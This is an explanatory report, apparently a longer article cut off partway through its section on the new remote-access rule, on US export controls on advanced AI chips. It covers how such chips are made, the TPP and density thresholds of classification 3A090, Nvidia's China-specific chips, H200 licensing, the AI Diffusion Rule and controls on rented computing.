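# Export controls on advanced AI chips and the monitoring of Chinese chipmaking

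## How AI chips are made and why governments restrict them

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models, and to the machines and memory used to make them. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies build some of those machines, have partly aligned their rules with the American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules. In November 2026 it also began to restrict rented computing, in which a Chinese company uses chips over a network without owning them.

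These controls have force because only a handful of companies can carry out certain steps of chip production.

### From design to server

Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market for AI chips, owns no chip factory. Its engineers design circuits with specialised software, most of it from US firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. Much of the circuitry they design is arithmetic units, because running an AI model consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers. Nvidia introduced units built for this in 2017. Each could multiply two four-by-four tables and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Later versions handle bigger tables.

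The finished design goes to TSMC in Taiwan, the leading foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others). TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and coats it with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one circuit layer onto the film, and other machines then etch that pattern into the surface or lay down metal. TSMC repeats this process layer by layer, dozens of times over several months. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print finer features than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can. Finer features allow more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, to fit in the same area. The industry calls each generation of this technology a process node and labels it in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means denser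 transistors, though it no longer measures any part of the chip.

A die is one piece cut from the wafer. The largest possible die is about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Roughly sixty dies of that size fit on a wafer, and some of them do not work. The share that work is called the yield. Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because one defect can ruin a die and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects are scattered evenly at a density D, the share of dies of area A with no defect is about e^(−D×A). With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45% of dies of 400 square millimetres would have no defect, compared with 26% of dies of 665 square millimetres.

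Arithmetic units sit idle if data reaches them too slowly, so most leading AI chips keep high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. SK Hynix of South Korea, Nvidia's main HBM supplier, stacks thin memory dies and connects them vertically, which fits a lot of memory into a small area. TSMC then packages the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. The interposer's thousands of short connections carry far more data than a circuit board could. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM this way. A mistake during packaging can waste every good part already in the package.

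People loosely call the finished package a chip too. Contract manufacturers mount it on boards with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and assemble the boards into servers. One Nvidia rack links 72 of these packages so they can share work at high speed.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, must complete the same steps with fewer suppliers. Its foundry is SMIC, the most advanced in China. SMIC has no EUV machines because nobody has ever sold one to China, so it uses DUV and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which is slower and costlier. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of which reportedly came from TSMC.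 The Ascend 950 of 2026, which depends much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks low yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies.

Memory is the tighter constraint. The 910C used HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, some of it stockpiled and some smuggled. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only now increasing its HBM output, so one version of the Ascend 950 probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can supply in volume. Huawei's chips are thus still partly foreign-made, and the number of them is a poor measure of Chinese manufacturing unless the origin of their parts is known.

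### Number times performance

Programmers can split the training of a model across thousands of chips, so a country's AI computing capacity is roughly the number of chips it has multiplied by the performance of each. Analysts usually measure performance relative to Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip and count capacity in "H100-equivalents".

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips, and its average chip would perform between six and seven times as well (about 3.9 H100-equivalents, compared with 0.6 for Huawei). Together, these differences would make Nvidia's total computing power about 26 times Huawei's.

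A company with weak chips can compensate by connecting more of them. Huawei does this with a system that joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. This approach uses many scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and the chips lose some speed when they wait for data from one another. Multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each gives a theoretical capacity that leaves out memory and software. Epoch AI expects Huawei's real capacity to be lower because Nvidia's software is more mature.

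The controls act on different parts of the formula. Limits on selling fast chips lower the performance of the chips China can import. Limits on lithography machines hold down the performance of the chips it can make, and limits on HBM hold down how many it can make.

### What each government says

The first of the chip rules, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), gives the military reasons for the controls. BIS wrote that it meant to limit "the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips" for uses contrary to US security and foreign policy interests. The uses it listed were faster military decisions, autonomous military systems, the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveillance of Chinese citizens. Older controls generally applied only when a seller knew of a forbidden use. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which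 joins civilian industry to the defence sector, had made such uses hard to identify.

By 2026 the stated worry had moved towards AI models themselves. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes computing power as a means to train models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The document uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" because an executive order requires the term. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media from the new limit on rented computing because it considered them less of a threat.

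The controls also have an economic aim, though their legal basis is security and foreign policy. The mission statement in BIS's press release for the November rule (BIS, 2026) includes "economic objectives" and "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), US actions have sought to sustain the American lead in chips and AI while slowing China's development of competitive capabilities. Economic aims can also favor sales. Some companies and analysts want more chips sold to China to earn revenue and keep Chinese buyers dependent on American products, while others respond that such sales would fill a gap in chip supply that China cannot yet fill itself.

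China rejects the security argument. On 17 November 2026 its foreign ministry called the latest rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The ministry said Washington had stretched the idea of national security too far and was suppressing China's high-tech industries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day, saying the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders and disrupted supply chains, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

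This complaint is partly accurate. US law does reach goods that foreign companies make and sell outside the United States, and the military-civil argument has no obvious limit, since almost any fast chip could serve an army. But China uses export controls too. It has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets to pressure Washington over the chip controls, according to the Congressional Research Service.

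### The legal parts

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its powers, which it exercises through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS can change these regulations quickly. Many of the chip rules are "interim final rules", which take effect before BIS opens them to public comment.

Each listed item has a control number, formally an Export Control Classification Number. The first digit gives the category (3 is electronics, 4 is computers) and the letter gives the type of item: A for equipment and components, B for production machines, D for software, E for technical know-how. BIS created 3A090 in October 2022 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers and boards that contain them. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its speed and, since 2023, also on its speed relative to its area. Paragraph 3A090.c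 covers HBM.

The control number and the destination together show whether a shipment needs an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular country or buyer, or for a particular use. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports between other countries, and transfers within a country. BIS can still approve shipments that need a licence. Under a "presumption of denial" it normally refuses, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from the first policy to the second. Sellers must still apply, but they have much more reason to hope for approval.

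Export rules sort destinations into country groups by the concern they raise. The most important group for chip controls is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Hong Kong counts as China for this purpose, and the chip rules name Macau separately. The rules apply based on a company's headquarters as well as its location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country still needs a licence for advanced chips. Guidance confirmed this in May 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains it.

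The Entity List names organisations that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, including Huawei and SMIC. Suppliers need a licence to send them controlled items. Because the list works by name, it is easy to get around. In 2020 Huawei sold its phone business, Honor. BIS did not list the new company, so Honor could again buy from and work with foreign firms. In 2025 BIS wrote an "Affiliates Rule" to cover any company at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended it during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

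The foreign direct product rule is the US control that best fits China's phrase "long-arm jurisdiction". Under the rule, an item made abroad falls under US controls if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose major equipment is the product of US technology. Each version of the rule adds a condition about who will receive the item or where it will go. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a case from June 2026. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch made sensors and car software in Germany. Key equipment in their plants was the product of US technology, and Bosch had "knowledge" that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. The goods therefore needed US licences, which Bosch did not have, and it paid about $36 million.

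Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on US tools, so the foreign direct product rule covers nearly all of their output. Suppose a Taiwanese assembler ships a server full of TSMC-made Nvidia chips to a Malaysian data centre owned by a Chinese company. The shipment never passes through the United States, but the rule still brings the server under the EAR. The server falls under classification 4A090, and it needs a licence because the data centre's owner is headquartered in China. Since November 2026, it would also need one because it is going to Malaysia.

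### The US measures by date

Single days are dates of publication unless the line indicates otherwise.

- 7 October 2022: BIS begins to restrict advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- January 2023: BIS extends these controls to Macau.
- 17 November 2023: Wider controls on chips, equipment and destinations, announced in October, take effect; see Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
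- 2 October 2024: Approved foreign data centres become able to receive chips without individual licences, as reported by Export Compliance Daily (2024).
- 5 December 2024: BIS adds controls on HBM and more chipmaking equipment, new foreign direct product rules and 140 Entity List names.
- 15 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some AI models.
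- 16 January 2025: BIS sets customer checks for foundries and chip packagers.
- March 2025: BIS adds 82 organisations to the Entity List.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and warns against using Huawei's Ascend chips.
- 2 September 2025: BIS withdraws the standing authorisations of Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China, effective 31 December.
- 16 September 2025: BIS adds 23 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.
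- 30 September 2025: BIS issues the Affiliates Rule.
- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year.
- 15 January 2026: BIS adopts case-by-case review for certain chips to China, carrying out a December announcement that, as Pillsbury recounts, allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 for a 25% fee.
- 31 May 2026: BIS issues its guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
- July 2026: BIS gives the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment.
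- 9 November 2026: BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.
- 19 November 2026: The rule on rented computing and five more countries takes effect and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- 23 November 2026: BIS adds seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026).

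## Deciding which chips need a licence

An exporter has to know before shipping whether a chip falls under 3A090, so BIS wrote a test that anyone can apply with a data sheet and a calculator. Chip designers can use the same test to work out exactly how far to cut a chip's specifications to stay outside the limits. Nvidia has twice built chips that fit just outside them, and both times the chips revealed something BIS had failed to measure.

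### Speed and density

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each step contains two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. Data sheets normally count both operations already, so in practice TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the input numbers. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out most of that advantage. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits, has a TPP of 4,800 in both cases. This example comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which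 reprints 3A090 in full.

If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts. BIS ignores the gain from sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips entries that are zero. The H100's TPP is easy to double by mistake, because Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, with only a footnote to show that the figure assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is 989.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 15,832.

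The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind that factories have used since roughly the 16 nm node. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

The limits for data-centre chips are:

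- 3A090.a: a TPP of 4,800 or more; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- 3A090.b: a TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92.

A data-centre chip under paragraph a needs a licence to go to China. One under paragraph b can qualify for an exception if the seller notifies BIS first. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both paragraphs if their TPP is under 4,800, which covers most gaming cards but not the fastest. In 2023 Nvidia told investors that the new limits would affect its RTX 4090 gaming card, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban*.

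The table applies the formulas to Nvidia's specifications for six chips. The A100 and A800 have dies of 826 square millimetres, and the other four have dies of about 814.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
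| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8), just below the 2,400 threshold in paragraph b. Because its TPP is above 1,600, a density limit of 3.2 also applies, but its density is 2.9, so the chip falls under neither paragraph.

Nvidia got the density that low by keeping a die as large as the H100's and disabling most of its arithmetic capacity. On a die of 400 square millimetres, the same TPP would give a density of exactly 5.92 and put the chip under paragraph a. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs a die of about 750 square millimetres to avoid the licence requirement, and the largest possible die is about 850. The density limit therefore makes a permitted chip expensive for its performance. The limit does not apply below a TPP of 1,600, so a buyer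 can still link many small chips, although this takes more wiring and power.

### The 2022 limits and the A800

The original version of 3A090 covered chips that reached a TPP of about 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. It had no density limit. BIS based both thresholds on the A100, which Nvidia had released in 2020. Limiting link speed seemed sensible because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

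But a chip had to reach both limits to need a licence, so Nvidia only had to get under one. It slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. Their peak processing performance stayed the same, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) pointed out. The chips were on sale within months of the first rule, according to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023).

Slower links turned out to be only a modest handicap. Programmers can arrange training so that chips send less data, or send it while they are still calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. BIS had already concluded that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

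In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed criterion and made a high TPP enough by itself to require a licence. It added the density limit because buyers might otherwise get round the rule by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller" chips (Hughes Hubbard, *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*). According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, the change also covered chips unrelated to Nvidia's redesign, including Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X.

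Nvidia had been able to sell the A800 and H800 legally in the meantime, and a new rule does not bring back chips already delivered. BIS faces the same problem whenever it announces a rule before it takes effect. When companies asked for longer delays to study the rules, BIS answered that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. It set a delay of about 30 days for the 2023 rule, then told Nvidia to comply sooner.

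Industry also complained that hardly anyone could understand the 2022 rule, and that cautious companies would stop legal sales as well. BIS disagreed, but simplified the calculations after consulting its technical advisory committees. A simpler test is easier to obey but also easier to design chips around, and I doubt any published threshold can avoid that trade-off.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

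The Bureau of Industry and Security described the density limit as "designed to preempt future workarounds". Rhodium Group read the 2023 rule as a warning to chip companies not to bother designing for China, since "the rules will catch up". Nvidia still designed the H20 for China and was selling it in 2024.

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, which makes it a poor chip for training. Its links are as fast as the H100's, because BIS no longer limited them, and its memory is faster. Neither TPP nor density accounts for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its memory.

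The rate at which a chip reads its memory matters most when a finished model is answering users. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, an H20 can read all 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could produce text for a single user about a fifth faster. At two operations per parameter, this would use under 3% of the H20's arithmetic capacity.

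The H20 loses its advantage when there are many users, because one reading of the parameters can serve all of them at once. In this idealised case, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. The H100 doesn't reach its own limit until about 295. Real systems also have to read stored data for each conversation, which favours the H20 because its memory is faster.

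This gap in the rule grows over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. As arithmetic units spend more time idle until data arrives, TPP becomes a worse guide to how well a chip runs models.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia reported to investors that month that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. These criteria measured the chip's usefulness better than the published limits in 3A090, which stayed the same. In July the administration reversed its decision and promised licences, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue.

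### Licences for the H200

The thresholds determine only whether a seller must apply for a licence. BIS also has to decide how it will review applications, and it can change that policy without amending 3A090. It did so for the H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 but faster memory.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) says the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20 and was the most powerful AI chip yet approved for China. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, opposed the decision. He wrote that it came partly from a fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, which he thought Huawei's production figures disproved. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that sales under controlled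 conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. These ceilings fit the two chips closely. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS counted memory bandwidth this time, but only in deciding how to treat an application, so a chip like the H20 still falls outside 3A090.

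Easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. A sample from every shipment must also be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory, so Nvidia's chips, which come from Taiwan, have to enter the country first. Washington raised tariffs on chips with the same performance at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The tariffs are probably how it means to collect its 25%, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

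Other conditions protect American buyers. The seller must certify that exports will not delay any US order or take factory capacity from chips for US customers. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. This limit is measured in number of products in the rule's introduction and in total processing performance (TPP) in its legal text, but both give the same result for a single chip model.

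The 50% cap could limit exports considerably. Before BIS published it, McGuire considered a case where Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026. Under the cap, Nvidia would first have to ship six million in the United States. McGuire's figures imply that Nvidia made about 2.3 million AI chips in 2024 and 4.5 million in 2025, and that a fifth of the 2025 chips were from the H200's generation. Even if all the 2024 chips and that fifth of the 2025 chips had been H200s sold in the United States, the cap would have been about 1.6 million when the rule appeared, so the true cap must have been lower. It rises with later US sales, but American customers have mostly moved on to newer chips.

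The conditions on use look weaker. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer screens its customers, and list any remote users in China and seven other countries. Most of this information has to come from the Chinese buyer. BIS justified its controls in 2022 by saying that military and civilian uses in China were hard to tell apart, and a buyer's own account does little to solve that problem.

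Outsiders cannot easily check how BIS has used its discretion. The law generally requires the agency to keep licensing data confidential, and the only forecast it has published was of about 100 extra licence applications a year. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, that it had earned no revenue from them yet, and that it did not know whether China would allow them to be imported.

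### China's limits on buying

A US licence is no use if the Chinese government blocks the purchase. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025, days after Trump's H200 announcement, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" that chip too (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

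McGuire thinks China almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. The only other explanation he considers is that Beijing did not realise how short of chips China was. The H200 decision a few months later fits his view. But Beijing may also have understood the shortage and accepted it, because every Nvidia chip a Chinese company buys is one it does not need from Huawei. This would better explain China's reported reluctance over the H200, since that was the better chip a negotiator would have been holding out for.

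The two explanations lead to different policies. If Beijing is bargaining, Washington will be tempted to offer a faster chip after each refusal. If Beijing is protecting Huawei's market, American offers will do little to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, which was one of the arguments for selling chips to China.

### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS could extend the H200 policy to faster chips as quickly as it adopted the original policy. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill led by Senator Jim Banks, would limit its freedom to do so. The bill would bar sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

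On 9 December 2026 the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defence policy act, which Congress was on track to pass within days. A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, had dropped out of the previous year's defence act after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The mood changed after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in early December about chips diverted to China. Beijing had objected to the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

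BIS already presumes denial of licences for Blackwell chips, which exceed the January ceilings. The bill would write that refusal into statute, preventing what McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls "future backsliding". A ban starting at Blackwell's level would leave the H200 policy in place.

### Fixed limits, moving limits and caps

The numerical limits in 3A090 have not changed since 2023, while chips have kept improving. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best chip's performance relative to a fixed limit grows about fourfold in three years and elevenfold in five. They put the gap between the best controlled chip and the best one available to China at 23.6 times before the H200 decision and 3.54 times after it. The second figure treats the H200 as freely available, although it still needs a licence. If the January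 ceilings stay fixed, the gap will return to 23.6 times in about four years.

Someone who wants the American lead to grow may welcome a fixed limit, but it has drawbacks. It gradually covers ordinary products such as gaming cards, and Chinese chips can overtake it. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's average chip in 2026 has a TPP of around 9,500, four times that of the H20. A limit so far below Huawei's chips reduces Nvidia's sales and protects less than it once did, though buyers who cannot get enough Huawei chips would still want H20s.

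BIS could instead let the limit rise with the frontier, for example by allowing chips with up to a quarter of the best chip's speed. A constant ratio would suit controls meant to keep a lead. But if the aim is to stop China from training a model that could help design weapons, a moving limit would eventually allow it, because the computing needed does not rise when Nvidia releases a better chip. BIS would also have to define the frontier. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that a popular estimate of chip progress, which mixes 16-bit and 4-bit results, shows nearly twice the growth they measured.

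BIS has tried scheduled increases on a small scale. Its checks for foundries include a transistor limit for chips without HBM that rises from 35 billion in 2027 to 40 billion in 2029. This is a 14% increase over two years, in which the best chips would become about 2.6 times as fast if the recent pace continued.

A cap on total quantity limits the number of chips multiplied by their performance. Designers gain little by making a chip slower to fit the rule, because a slower chip only uses less of the allowance. The AI Diffusion Rule set TPP allocations for some countries, and applicants had to add up the TPP of every chip they wanted to send, according to rule text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The November 2026 rule also uses a total, limiting the computing that a data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence to 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is equivalent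 to about 758 H100s.

A cap works only if someone keeps count across sellers and over several years, and smuggled chips are never counted. Buyers can also split their orders between companies or sites, so BIS counts linked data centres together.

A cap measured only in TPP would also repeat the mistake that let the H20 through, by ignoring memory bandwidth. A buyer allowed 12 million TPP of any chips could take about 758 H200s or 5,070 H20s, and the H20s would have more than five times as much memory bandwidth in total. A company that mainly wants to run models would therefore do better to choose the slower chip.

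## Covering third countries, rented computing and foreign foundries

The limits in 3A090 apply when someone ships a chip to China or to a Chinese company. Chinese companies found three ways to get restricted computing without such a shipment. A company in Singapore or Malaysia with no visible Chinese parent could buy the chips and use them to serve Chinese customers. A Chinese company could rent chips directly from any foreign data centre. A chip designer could order processor dies from a foreign foundry and pass them to Huawei. Buying and renting were legal until November 2026, provided nobody lied about who the buyer was. The foundry route was legal only if the dies were not really for Huawei, and the foundry had few ways to tell.

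### Chips in third countries

In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries, chiefly in the Middle East and Central Asia, and to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. It did not extend the requirement to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, so a company with a Singapore address could buy any number of chips without a licence. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, bought billions of dollars' worth this way, according to McGuire.

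The Biden administration responded by requiring licences worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before the change of president in January 2025. The rule also introduced the first control on the weights (the learned parameters) of the most capable closed AI models. It was one of several chip rules issued in the administration's last weeks, which Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes.

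The rule sorted destinations into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could still buy chips for use in those countries with little restriction. The United States would still refuse exports to China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Nearly all other countries, including Singapore, Brazil, India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier.

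A middle-tier country could import up to 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double this limit. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the limit. Companies that met security standards could apply for much larger allocations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the aim as giving large clusters of chips to those willing to accept safety and security conditions. American cloud companies could get one approval for all their sites, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

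Industry and several US allies protested. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that customers in the middle tier would stop trusting American supply and turn to China. This was more plausible in the long run than in 2025, when Huawei could not make enough chips for China. But governments planning data centres for the next decade do consider the long run, and Poland and Switzerland had reason to resent being in the same tier as countries that Washington trusted far less.

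Most companies would have had to comply with the rule by 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster points out that some of it merely restated older guidance and that companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule settled this by removing most of the text. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception that lets companies move chips between countries for manufacturing.

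The replacement is much narrower. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the US export control system.

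Companies headquartered in the US, or whose parent company is, are exempt in the five countries if their shipments are reported. Morrison Foerster says the exporter must report them, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a ceiling, whereas the tiers would have limited it to 7% of its computing there. This gives it an advantage over a Malaysian competitor, which must apply for a licence and has no published allocation, though it faces no national ceiling either.

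BIS presumably treats them differently because it can inspect and punish an American company more easily. But the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, which shell companies are used to disguise. McGuire points out that the controls also do not stop anyone from selling AI chips to a Chinese firm inside the United States, because such a sale is not an export. His example is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres would already have the chips by the time it needed a licence to send them abroad.

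With only five countries on the list, buyers also have a reason to try others, such as the Philippines. BIS can add countries, but probably only after chips have turned up there. The tiers had no such gap because they covered every country, but they caused a dispute with most of the world.

### Why renting was legal

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The law covered items that cross a border or change hands. A customer who logs in to a distant computer receives results but no chip, and in BIS's view receives no software either unless he can download it.

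That position was reasonable when renting meant a few hours on a scientific cluster. After 2023 it meant, strangely, that a Chinese company needed a licence to own a single H100 in Malaysia but not to rent ten thousand there. Ordinary commercial customers were free to rent, but BIS warned in May 2025 that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train models for Chinese companies in support of weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

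American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* counted cloud access among the "critical regulatory gaps", and Congress tried to close that gap with legislation. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would have amended the 2018 Act to deal with remote access directly. That same month, BIS made it easier to sell H200s to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described this combination as "mixed signals".

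The argument for renting out chips rather than selling them is that the owner of a data centre can see who logs in, and can cut a customer off within minutes if the rules change. Nobody can do that once a chip has been sold to a buyer in Shanghai. But a model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained on owned chips, and the customer can keep the model when the contract ends. The argument is therefore stronger for running models than for training them.

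### Section 744.24 step by step

BIS found a way to act without the bill. The 2018 Act already covers moving the chips, so the new section 744.24 of the regulations requires a licence for moving them, and the rental triggers that requirement. The 2009 opinion still applies, but more narrowly.

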